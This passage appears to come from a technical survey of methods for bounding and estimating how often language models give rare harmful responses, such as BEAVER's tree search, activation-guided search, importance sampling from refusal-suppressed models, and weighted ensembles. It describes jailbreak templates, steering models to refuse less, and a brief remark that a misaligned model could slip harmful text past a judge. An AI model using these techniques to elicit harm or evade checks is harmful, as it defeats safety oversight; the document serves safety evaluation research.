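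In this example, the program could have applied the judge earlier. Once a response contains `rm`, no later token can remove it, so the program can count the whole 0.12 as harmful without checking any continuations. It can count the 0.05 for `chmod` in the same way. The lower bound then rises to 0.17, with three fewer model calls. BEAVER uses this shortcut when the judge's rule allows it.

### What the tolerance guarantees

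Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable unfinished prefix first reaches a given tolerance in as few model calls as any method that starts from an empty tree and expands one prefix per call. Any such method has to expand every unfinished prefix with a probability above the tolerance. Because a prefix is always at least as probable as its continuations, taking the most probable one first expands only these prefixes.

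The number of calls also has a simple limit. Two different prefixes of the same length can't both begin the same output, so the probabilities of all prefixes of one length add up to at most one. Fewer than 1/ε of them can therefore have a probability above a tolerance of ε. For responses of up to L tokens, the total number of calls is less than

L / ε.

With 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, the limit is 32,000 calls. Doubling the length only doubles the limit, although the full tree grows exponentially.

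However, a small tolerance doesn't guarantee a small gap between the bounds. Suppose a model has ten equally likely choices at every step. After three tokens, each of the 1,000 prefixes has probability 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search stops there, after 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 calls. If the judge can't classify any response from its first three tokens, all the probability is still unresolved, and the bounds are zero and one.

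The optimality theorem applies to the largest unresolved item but not to the total, so another search order could settle more prompts. In one test with code, favoring branches where the search had already found harmful responses certified 73 prompts as safe, compared with 54 for the standard order, but used 30% more calls.

A real vocabulary also makes the tree very wide. At each step, BEAVER keeps at most 500 tokens, and only as many as it needs to cover 99% of the probability. It adds the discarded probability to the gap between the bounds, so they still hold for the full model.

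### Tests on three kinds of harm

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each:

- **Privacy:** The prompt gives five people's names and email addresses, then asks for another person's address. A response is harmful if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from a public collection of Enron emails. Responses have up to 16 tokens.
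- **Secure code:** The model continues a C or C++ file that stops just before an insecure line. A response is harmful if it matches one of a set of patterns for insecure code. Responses have up to 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity:** The model finishes a sentence chosen to provoke toxic text. A response is harmful if a classifier called Detoxify gives it, or any beginning of it, a toxicity score of at least 0.5. Responses have up to 32 tokens.

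Every prompt also has instructions designed to weaken the model's safeguards, so the results say little about ordinary use. BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if the lower bound on harm is above 10%, and as safe if the upper bound is at most 10%. Otherwise, the prompt is undecided. These are the results for toxicity:

| Model | Average bounds on harm | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
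| Qwen3-4B | 9% to 32% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% to 43% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% to 99.6% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% to 97% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% to 98% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The bounds are wide, but they are often enough to tell whether a prompt's chance of a harmful response is above or below 10%. Secure code was harder, with 46% of all results undecided. Privacy was much easier because the models usually chose among a few likely addresses. BEAVER needed 15 to 26 calls per privacy prompt, and the average gap between the bounds was at most 4.3 percentage points for any model.

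Checking a prompt took about two minutes for secure code or toxicity, with 32 prompts running at once. The bounds have no sampling error, but the software that runs the models returns slightly different probabilities each time, so two runs with the same settings classified between 3 and 6 of the 300 prompts differently.

The paper compares BEAVER with a sampling verifier that had the same limit on calls, which was 2,500 per prompt for secure code and toxicity. On toxicity, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the sampling verifier, with 4.4 times fewer calls. On secure code, it did so 1.2 times as often, with 1.5 times fewer calls. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed about 13 times as many calls. The 7.6 is the ratio of the totals for all five models, although the abstract describes it as a maximum. For individual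 models, the ratio ranges from about 5 to 23.

### What 78 ordinary samples would settle

The sampling verifier draws responses from the model and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones it has seen, rather than counting how many are harmful. If it draws 78 responses and all are toxic and distinct, each with a probability of one in a million, its lower bound on the chance of harm is only 0.0078%. Yet 78 toxic responses out of 78 are strong evidence that the model nearly always gives toxic responses.

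The usual way to turn such a count into bounds is a Clopper–Pearson interval. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) explains that this interval is based directly on the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation. If x of n responses are harmful, the lower end of the 95% interval is the harm rate at which x or more harmful responses would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which x or fewer would. For 78 out of 78, the interval runs from 95% to 100%.

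A maximum of 2,500 calls allows about 78 responses of 32 tokens. This is what different counts would settle at the 10% threshold:

| Harmful responses out of 78 | 95% interval for the harm rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 4.6% | below 10% |
| 2 | 0.3% to 9.0% | below 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% to 10.8% | undecided |
| 13 | 9.2% to 26.8% | undecided |
| 14 | 10.2% to 28.3% | above 10% |

A prompt with a true harm rate of 30% would produce at least 14 harmful responses more than 99% of the time, and a prompt with a rate of 1% would produce two or fewer about 96% of the time. Most undecided prompts would have rates fairly close to 10%.

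For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, the published lower bounds on the chance of a harmful response average 68% across 300 prompts. Since no bound can exceed 100%, more than 160 of the prompts must have a harm rate of at least 30%. Ordinary intervals would have identified nearly all of these, while the sampling verifier certified only 52 prompts as risky. BEAVER certified 281, which is 5.4 times as many as the sampling verifier but less than twice as many as ordinary intervals would have found.

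BEAVER used fewer than 2,500 calls on each of these prompts and about 595 on average, and 595 calls are enough for only 18 samples. Six harmful responses among the 18 would put the rate above 10%, and a prompt with a rate of 68% would almost always produce that many. But even 18 safe responses would leave an upper limit of about 19%, so a sample this small could never show that a prompt is safe.

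The appendices compare BEAVER with the sampling verifier, other search orders and a competing search method, but not with Clopper–Pearson intervals for individual prompts. Some of BEAVER's advantage on toxicity may also come from stopping at the first toxic words and counting every possible continuation as harmful, whereas the sampling verifier counts only the complete response it drew.

The ordinary interval, however, can be wrong. If a prompt's harm rate is just under 10%, the interval has up to a 2.5% chance of wrongly placing it above 10%. The auditor also has to choose the number of samples in advance, because checking the interval after every response and using the result to decide when to stop raises the error rate. The auditor can stop BEAVER at any time, and its bounds only get tighter as it runs.

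### From single prompts to a population of prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals for a different purpose, to estimate what share of a large set of prompts is risky. For each task, they built a set of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts by combining requests with instructions meant to weaken safeguards, and drew the 300 test prompts from it at random. For Qwen3-4B on privacy, BEAVER certified 153 of the 300 as risky, which gives a 95% interval of 45% to 57% for the whole set.

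The lower end is also a lower limit on the share of prompts that are truly risky, because undecided prompts count as not risky. The upper end applies only to the share that BEAVER would certify as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, 54 of the sampled prompts are certainly risky and 142 are certainly safe, so the true number of risky prompts in the sample could be anywhere from 54 to 158.

For privacy, the lower limit is at least 42% for every model. The lowest limits are 27% for secure code and 14% for toxicity, so the detailed results don't support the paper's introduction, which gives the 42% figure for all three tasks.

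The certificate depends on verdicts for 300 prompts. Each verdict has no sampling error, but generalizing from those prompts to the full set introduces some. The certificate applies only to the set that the team built.

### Why the gap closes slowly

A harm rate of 10% is high. For rarer events, the gap itself becomes the problem. Wadhwa and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with three different tolerances and enough calls to reach each one:

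| Tolerance | Calls, secure code | Average gap | Calls, toxicity | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39% | 82 | 27% |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25% | 561 | 22% |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15% | 4,068 | 18% |

Each tenfold cut in the tolerance takes five to seven times as many calls but shrinks the gap between the upper and lower bounds by less than 40%. At the lowest tolerance, the average gap on secure code is still about 1,500 times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The upper bound on harm can't be lower than the gap, so these bounds can't show that a failure is rare.

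If the secure-code trend continued, reaching an average gap of 1% would take roughly 80 million calls per prompt. The program would also have to discard less at each step, because with the standard settings, discarded tokens and prefixes alone account for about 2% of the probability. By comparison, 300 ordinary samples with no harmful responses take fewer than 10,000 calls and give an upper limit of 1% on the chance of a harmful response, with 95% confidence.

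The cause is high entropy, as it was for beam search on GPT-2. Certifying a prompt as safe is especially hard because the judge usually can't rule out harm until a response is finished, although a few words can be enough to prove it.

The bounds are much tighter when decoding settings concentrate the probability on fewer tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B at a temperature of 0.7, limiting each step to the most probable tokens that together cover 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 20. The average gap fell to 1.1% for secure code and 3.6% for toxicity, with about 300 calls per prompt. For secure code, the number of undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9. These bounds apply only to systems that use the same settings, and the average gaps are still far too large to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

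### Lower bounds from a guided search

A lower bound alone can be useful for rare events because it proves that a model can fail. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful responses directly instead of starting with the most probable responses.

The researchers first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from a model without safeguards. They run these through the model under test and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Subtracting the average activations for the harmless group from those for the harmful group gives a direction associated with harm. The program scores each unfinished response, or prefix, by multiplying its probability by how closely its activations match this direction, then expands the prefix with the highest score. When the judge labels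 a prefix harmful, the program adds that prefix's probability to the lower bound.

The bound holds even if the direction is a poor guide, because the direction only affects where the program searches. The program computes the bound from the model's probabilities and the judge's verdicts. A poor direction leads to a low or zero bound.

In one experiment, the team asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed about 1,000 generated tokens in total. Ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, so its 95% interval at a temperature of 0.8 ran from zero to 4.9%. The guided search found harmful responses with a total probability of at least 6 × 10⁻⁷, about 1 in 1.7 million. At that minimum rate, sampling would need around five million responses for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one.

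The search also found that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, occasionally begins its response with the token "IAA", after which it tends to give the harmful answer. A developer could use such examples to retrain the model.

These results still leave a wide range, since the harm rate for Llama 3.2 3B could be anywhere from 1 in 1.7 million to 1 in 20. The lower bound is proven, while the upper bound holds with 95% confidence. The bounds also depend heavily on temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound for the same prompt is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, too small to matter in practice, although the true rate may be much higher.

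Wadhwa and colleagues compared their own implementation of the guided search with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, using two models. BEAVER certified more prompts as risky in all four cases. On toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, for example, it certified 47 prompts and the guided search certified 20. The guided search also can never certify a prompt as safe. But the comparison used the 10% threshold, where the harmful responses are often among the most probable ones. It doesn't show which method would find more harmful responses when they occur at a rate of one in a million, the kind of case the guided search is meant for.

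### A tree with two branches per step

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller tree. Its trimming rule comes from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), which applied methods for verifying random processes to text generation. At each step, the program keeps the fewest tokens that cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two. After eight tokens, there are at most 256 beginnings of a response. Another language model judges each one, and the program adds up the probabilities of those judged harmful.

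If the top two tokens always covered at least 99% of the probability at each step, the tree would keep at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the total. If they covered only 80% at each step, it would keep 17%. Kapoor and colleagues treat the discarded probability as unknown, so their sum is a lower bound on the chance of a beginning that the judge would call harmful. Adding the discarded probability would give an upper bound, but they don't report one.

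Four models gave no harmful responses to 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. The tree found a 0.211 probability of a harmful response for Mistral 7B and probabilities between 0.002 and 0.004 for the other three. If the judge is right about the eight-token beginnings, Mistral's refusals are much less reliable than the greedy test suggests.

The team also checked the scores against ordinary sampling. They combined 30 requests with 18 jailbreak templates (standard ways of rewording a request to get past a model's safeguards) and drew 100 full responses for each combination. A different model judged these responses. Combinations with higher tree scores tended to produce more harmful responses, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. Choosing the template with the highest score for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful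 responses as choosing one at random.

The scores are therefore useful for deciding which prompts to test further, but less reliable for ranking models. With the best template for each request, Mistral 7B scored 0.78 and two Qwen models scored 0.91. Mistral may be safer under attack, or the tree may have discarded more of Mistral's probability. An upper bound for each model would help distinguish these explanations.

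### The judge and the length limit

All of these guarantees bound the chance that the judge labels a response harmful. In the privacy task, the judge checks whether an address is on the list, not whether it belongs to the person in the prompt. The five examples also share an email domain, so a model might sometimes guess a real address from the pattern without having memorized it.

Simple judges can be badly wrong about individual responses. In an experiment about breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it named any of three software tools, including Scapy, a general-purpose networking package. A response that warned against hacking and then listed Scapy for "network-related tasks" counted as harmful. Such errors matter most for rare events. If the judge wrongly flags responses with a total probability of one in a million, a proven lower bound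 of one in a million is no evidence of real harm.

A stricter or looser judge also changes the results. In an earlier test by Wadhwa and colleagues with 318 toxic prompts, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Ordinary sampling also depends on the judge, but it needs far fewer verdicts. BEAVER's average tree for toxicity had about 3,400 nodes, each requiring one classifier call, and these calls took 73% of the running time. Using a large language model as the judge would make BEAVER much slower. By comparison, 78 samples need only 78 verdicts if the judge scores complete responses.

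The length limit matters at least as much. BEAVER treats a response that reaches 32 tokens as finished, so a verdict of "safe" covers only those tokens. A model could begin with a warning and give dangerous instructions afterward. The first eight tokens show even less, often only whether the model has started to comply or refuse.

Raising the limit on response length weakens the bounds. For a 32-token response to have a probability above 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least 0.81. For a 500-token response, it must be at least 0.986, which is unlikely for anything except memorized or highly predictable text. The number of calls would still be below L/ε, but the search would leave almost every complete response unresolved. It could still prove that a response would be harmful if the judge detected the harm early in the text, but it could rarely prove that a long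 response would be safe.

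## Sampling for harmful responses that are rare on a fixed prompt

Guaranteed bounds are too wide to measure a failure that happens once in 10,000 responses. Plain sampling can measure it, but needs about a million responses to get the relative error down to 10%. Several recent methods need fewer samples because they generate harmful responses more often than the model would, then correct for the difference. Their estimates come without guarantees and can be inaccurate without any visible sign.

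### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues ran their test of 313 harmful requests, described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, on five models. None of the requests used a jailbreak. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
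|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test doesn't distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B. With a moderate number of samples, Llama gives harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reverses after about 1,000 samples per request. This can happen if Qwen fails on a smaller set of requests but fails on them more often. Which model is safer depends on how many times users repeat a request.

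Judge errors could account for some of the results in the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe responses, a model that never gave a harmful response would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate on that model's responses is at most about 1 in 50,000, assuming this rate is the same for every request. The rate could be higher for other models.

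A request that fails once in 10,000 samples also looks the same in the table as one that fails half the time. An auditor needs a failure probability for each request to tell them apart.

### Sampling from an altered model

For events defined by tokens, a program can forbid every token that would rule out the event. There is no such list of tokens for harm, so Angell and colleagues use an altered version of the model as the proposal. They change the model's internal activations by an adjustable amount while it runs, which makes it refuse less often.

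The weights work as before: each is a response's exact probability under the original model, divided by its exact probability under the proposal. Safe responses count as zero in the average. Suppose the original model has only two possible harmful responses, A and B:

| Response | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00006 | 0.3 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.00003 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
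| All safe responses | 0.99991 | 0.6 | counted as 0 |

The expected value of the estimate is 0.3 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.0003 = 0.00009, which is the true probability of harm. With 500 samples, the relative standard error is about 6%. Plain sampling would need about 3.5 million samples to reach the same error. The reduction in samples is much smaller in practice, because a real model can phrase a harmful response in an enormous number of ways, and the altered model won't raise all their probabilities by the same factor.

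A stronger alteration produces more harmful responses, but they look less like the ones the original model would write. Angell and colleagues use two other settings to keep the proposal close to the original. One mixes the two models' next-token probabilities at each step, and the other switches back to the original model after a set number of tokens.

As with token events, nobody can sample directly from the ideal proposal, which here is the original model's distribution restricted to harmful responses. The team therefore looks for the settings that come closest to it, using the cross-entropy method:

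1. The program generates responses with randomly chosen settings, and the judge picks out the harmful ones.
2. It weights each harmful response to correct for how it was generated, so that together they represent the original model's harmful responses.
3. For each combination of settings, it computes the weighted average of the log-probabilities that the proposal would give these responses. It chooses the combination with the highest average.

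The third step only scores existing text, so comparing many combinations takes little computation. The team used 10% of the requests to choose the settings for each model, then applied those settings to all 313.

### When a few samples dominate

A weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models build up over a long response. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2 across tokens. If the tokens are independent, the standard deviation over 200 tokens is 0.2 × √200, or about 2.8, so weights commonly differ from the typical one by a factor of 17. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the auditor would need roughly 3,000 (e⁸) times as many samples as with equal weights.

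Switching back to the original model after 10 tokens solves most of this problem, because every later token has a ratio of exactly one. The factor of 3,000 falls to about 1.5. However, the original model may then start refusing again.

A more serious problem arises when the proposal rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose the example above has a third harmful response, C, with probability 0.0009 under the original model but only 0.0001 under the altered one. The true probability of harm is now 0.00099, and C has a weight of 9.

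Although the estimator is unbiased, almost no run gives an estimate close to the true probability. About 95% of runs with 500 samples never draw C. They return about 0.00009, roughly one-eleventh of the true probability, even though their estimated standard error is about 6%. In most of the other runs, a single draw of C adds 9/500, or 0.018, to the estimate, which is 18 times the true probability.

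This could happen with a real model, because altering the model to suppress refusals favors some kinds of harmful response over others. For example, a proposal for Phi-4 that almost never starts a response with "IAA", the token found by the guided search, would miss the harmful answers that tend to follow that token.

One run still gives the auditor a lower limit on the true probability. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. If the auditor fixed the proposal in advance, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore gives 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 1 in 200,000. The run gives no upper limit, because the auditor can't tell from the samples whether a response like C exists. Plain sampling gives an upper limit even when it finds no failures.

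### Where the check against plain sampling runs out

For most requests, Angell and colleagues' estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with the results of 10,000 plain samples. They report matching the plain results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including estimates of probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 weighted samples. At that probability, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful responses about 95% of the time.

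For every model, the settings chosen by the cross-entropy method also gave a lower error than any fixed alteration strength the team tried. Savings in computation are probably smaller than savings in samples, because mixing the two models requires running both at each step.

The team ran a similar test on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

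The plain sampling results are too imprecise to check the smallest estimates. Ten harmful responses out of 10,000 give a 95% interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain one harmful response on average.

The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful responses. For a request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000, this happens about 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the plain estimate is at least ten times too high, so even a perfect importance-sampling estimate would appear too low.

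Some published estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. No practical number of plain samples could confirm an estimate that small. If the original model has another way of failing with a probability of one in a million, both methods would probably miss it, and the true probability would be 200,000 times the estimate.

The method also requires access to the model's internal activations, and its estimates depend on the judge. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful responses that the judge fails to detect.

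### Tilting the distribution in stages

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a different kind of proposal, borrowed from statistical physics. They give each text a numerical score and tilt the model's distribution by multiplying each text's probability by e^(b × score), where b sets the strength of the tilt. They then rescale the results to add up to one.

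Suppose a model produces texts scoring 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. With b = 1, the three factors are 1, 148 and 22,026. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 5%, 83% and 12%, so texts scoring 10 go from one in 10,000 samples to about one in eight.

The model can't generate text from the tilted distribution directly, so the program uses a Markov chain that repeatedly revises one text. At each step, the program cuts the current text at some point and has the original model write a new ending. It generally accepts the new text if the score rises, and accepts it with a probability of about e^(b × change in score) if the score falls.

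In an example from a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues tilt sampling towards text that is hard to read. The chain moves from "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which scores −3.86, to "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26. The next proposal replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy" and scores 0.91. The program has a 0.87 probability of accepting this proposal but happens to reject it, so the text stays the same.

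A chain that starts with a strong tilt can take a long time to reach the rare texts. The program therefore raises the tilt in ten stages, and each stage begins where the last one ended. It then combines the samples from all the stages. A text with score s gets the weight

1 / Σ_j [ α_j × e^(b_j × s) / Z_j ],

where α_j is the share of samples from stage j, b_j is that stage's tilt, and Z_j is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. The constants are unknown, but each is an average that the program can estimate from the weighted samples, so it solves for all of them together.

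The original model's probability cancels out of each ratio, so these weights depend only on the score. They aren't products of per-token ratios, as they are with an altered model. But successive texts in a chain are similar, so a million of them contain less information than a million independent samples.

### What the tilted samples found

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often the model would continue one fixed prompt with text that is very hard to read, as measured by the Automated Readability Index, a score that rises with the length of words and sentences. They gave the staged method and plain sampling about 400 million tokens each, enough for about four million plain samples of 100 tokens.

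The staged method found texts across the whole range of scores, including the extremes, where plain sampling found few or none. In their talk, the team report estimating probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples and describe this as a 10⁸-fold improvement. That factor is the 10¹⁴ plain samples needed to see such an event once on average, divided by a million. The paper's readability estimates used about seven million samples.

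Plain sampling can't check probabilities this small, so the team relied on signs that the chains had settled. They discarded the first 10% of each chain, removed stages in which separate chains disagreed, and compared the results with those from chains half as long. Some estimates for the rarest scores changed by nearly their full value, so they are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. These checks would miss any kind of text that no chain had reached.

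Many of the hardest texts were repetitive, including one about a friend named "Trurururu" in which the syllable "ru" repeats dozens of times. The model gives some of these texts a high probability, although nothing like them appears in its training stories.

Re and colleagues repeated the readability experiment with 6.68 million generations and added potentials, the running forecasts described earlier for phrase counts. For each of 64 score ranges, they trained simple predictors of whether an unfinished text's final score would fall in that range. To limit bias, they trained each predictor on part of the data and applied it to the rest.

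The potentials reduced the median variance by 12%, about as much as 900,000 extra generations would. Even a potential that only averages over the last token reduced it by 8%, because the last token sometimes determines which range a text falls into. A 12% cut in variance lowers the standard error by only 6%, so nearly all of the gain over plain sampling still comes from the tilt. But using the potentials requires no new text if the program saved the next-token probabilities.

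The staged method needs a score that rises gradually as a text gets closer to the event. A yes-or-no judge can't guide the chain until the chain happens to find a harmful response. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother score that correlates with the property of interest, and they list a safety measure on a larger model as future work.

### Copying the most promising beginnings

Another approach, sequential Monte Carlo, generates many responses in parallel. At each step, the program extends every response by one token, gives it a weight, then copies responses with high weights and drops some of the others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapts a version in which the weights also account for how each response is likely to continue.

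The weights come from a twist function, which estimates how likely a prefix is to lead to the event. The ideal twist is the same as the ideal potential from the phrase section. In the small tree, a proposal that follows the ideal twist samples c first 71% of the time, because most of the event's probability is on sequences that start with c. The restricted proposal, which accounts only for the next token, samples c first 40% of the time.

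With the ideal twist, the first weight is always 0.113, the exact probability, and every later weight is 1. In practice, a neural network has to learn to approximate the ideal twist from examples, and examples of a very rare event are hard to find.

Dividing a target distribution's unnormalized probabilities by the normalizing constant Z makes them add up to one. If the target is the model's distribution restricted to harmful responses, Z is the probability that the model gives a harmful response. The program estimates Z by averaging the weights at each step and multiplying the averages. This estimate is unbiased for any twist function, but a poor twist function gives it a high variance.

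Zhao and colleagues also prove lower and upper bounds on log Z. The lower bound is the average, over many runs, of the logarithm of the estimate of Z. The upper bound is the same average over runs in which one of the responses is an exact sample from the target distribution and the program always keeps at least one copy of it.

Unlike the guaranteed bounds from searching the tree, these bounds hold only on average, so a single run can fall on the wrong side of the true value. They are also hard to use for rare harmful responses. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the lower bound is useless if any run could return zero. The upper bound requires a harmful response drawn from the original model, and for a one-in-a-million event, finding one by plain sampling takes a million attempts on average.

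### Successors designed for rare events

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) builds on multilevel splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. The method raises a threshold on the score in steps. At each step, it discards the samples below the threshold and replaces them with modified copies of the remaining samples. If 10% of the samples pass each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

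Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate all text with the original model, without the altered model or the learned twist. Their program regularly sorts the unfinished responses into groups. Suppose there are eight responses, each with a weight of 1/8, and only one looks likely to turn harmful. The program might continue with four copies of that response, each with a weight of 1/32, and four drawn from the other seven, each with a weight of 7/32. The two groups keep their total weights of 1/8 and 7/8, so the final estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups.

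Low variance still requires good groups. Early in a response, the judge's score poorly predicts how the response will end, so the best versions first group responses by the model's internal activations and switch to the score later.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on toxic stories from TinyStories-33M. For one prompt, about a million plain samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. That is only 13 toxic stories, so the reference has a relative standard error of about 28%, and the reported errors of 1% to 10% can't separate the methods. The spread across 40 runs of 14,336 samples each is more informative:

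| Method | Standard deviation | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Altered model, as in Angell and colleagues | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |

Liu and colleagues report the efficiency only for their own method. By the same formula, both earlier methods are less efficient than plain sampling on this prompt, even though about 45% of their samples were toxic. This happens when a few samples with large weights dominate the estimate. Rare large estimates also make the standard deviations uncertain, so the ranking could change with more runs.

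The team also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. In the disinformation category, the reference probability was 2.6%. The average estimate was 1.8% for the altered model, 1.2% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 2.2% for the weighted ensemble. However, the alteration didn't make harmful responses more common. They made up 2.3% of the altered model's responses, slightly less than for the original model, so the test is weak evidence of how a well-chosen proposal would perform. An event this common also doesn't need a special method, since 1,024 plain samples would contain about 27 harmful responses.

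The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples. The altered model and twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave estimates about 60% too low because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The best weighted-ensemble estimates were within about 2% of the reference. An auditor who revises the judge would therefore need new samples from the altered model or twisted sequential Monte Carlo, but could reuse plain or weighted-ensemble samples.

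## Failures that are rare across a distribution of prompts

The methods in the previous section estimate how often a model fails on one fixed prompt. An auditor may also want to know how often it fails across a distribution of prompts. If the model uses greedy decoding, each prompt has only one output, so all the randomness is in the input. The probability of a failure is then the total probability of the prompts that cause it.

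An exact answer requires running the model on every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^k prompts of k tokens, or about 10¹¹⁷ for 25-token prompts and a vocabulary of 48,262. The probability of each prompt may be easy to compute, but finding out how the model responds to it requires running the model.

### A rare answer to a random prompt

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a simple version of this problem. A program draws each token of a prompt independently, and the model returns its most probable next token. The task is to estimate the probability that the model returns a particular target token.

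The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions. One distribution strings together random English words. Another produces random pieces of Python code that end in a colon. In a third, each prompt begins with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capital letters.

The ground truth for each model and distribution came from running about 4.3 billion (2³²) random prompts. Up to 256 target tokens were selected, with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had a budget of about 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls per target. With that budget, plain sampling has only about a 0.007% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion token.

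### Searching for prompts that cause the answer

Two of the methods use importance sampling, as in the previous section, but over prompts instead of responses. Suppose a prompt has two words, each drawn from 1,000 equally likely words, and the model gives the target answer only after "red fox". The true probability is one in a million. If the proposal picks "red" as the first word half the time and "fox" as the second word half the time, a quarter of its prompts produce the target answer. Each of those prompts has a weight of (0.001 / 0.5)², or 0.000004, so the expected estimate is a quarter of that, or one in a million.

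Both methods use gradients to find a good proposal. The gradients estimate how much a different token in the prompt would raise the target's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The first method, ITGIS, makes helpful tokens more likely at each position separately. This doesn't work if the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens match, because no single token is more helpful than the others.

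The second method, MHIS, can find such combinations. It runs a Markov chain that changes one token of a prompt at a time and tends to accept changes that raise the target's logit. It chooses which changes to try with a method from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. The budgets are only roughly equal, because computing gradients takes extra computation and MHIS discards about 33,000 samples while its chains settle.

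### Extrapolating from internal activations

Importance sampling returns zero if it never finds a prompt that leads to the target output. Wu and Hilton's other two methods can estimate the probability without finding such a prompt. They run the model on random prompts, fit a probability distribution to its activations or logits, and calculate how often that distribution would lead to the target output.

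The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, looks at the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit. If the gap averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2 and follows a bell curve, the target comes out on top when the gap is at least six standard deviations above its average. This happens about once in a billion prompts. (The version in the experiments uses a slightly different formula with fitted constants.)

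Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation vector from the end of the network into two parts, the component along a chosen direction and the remainder. It then combines the first part from every prompt with the second part from every other prompt, so 65,536 real activations give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target.

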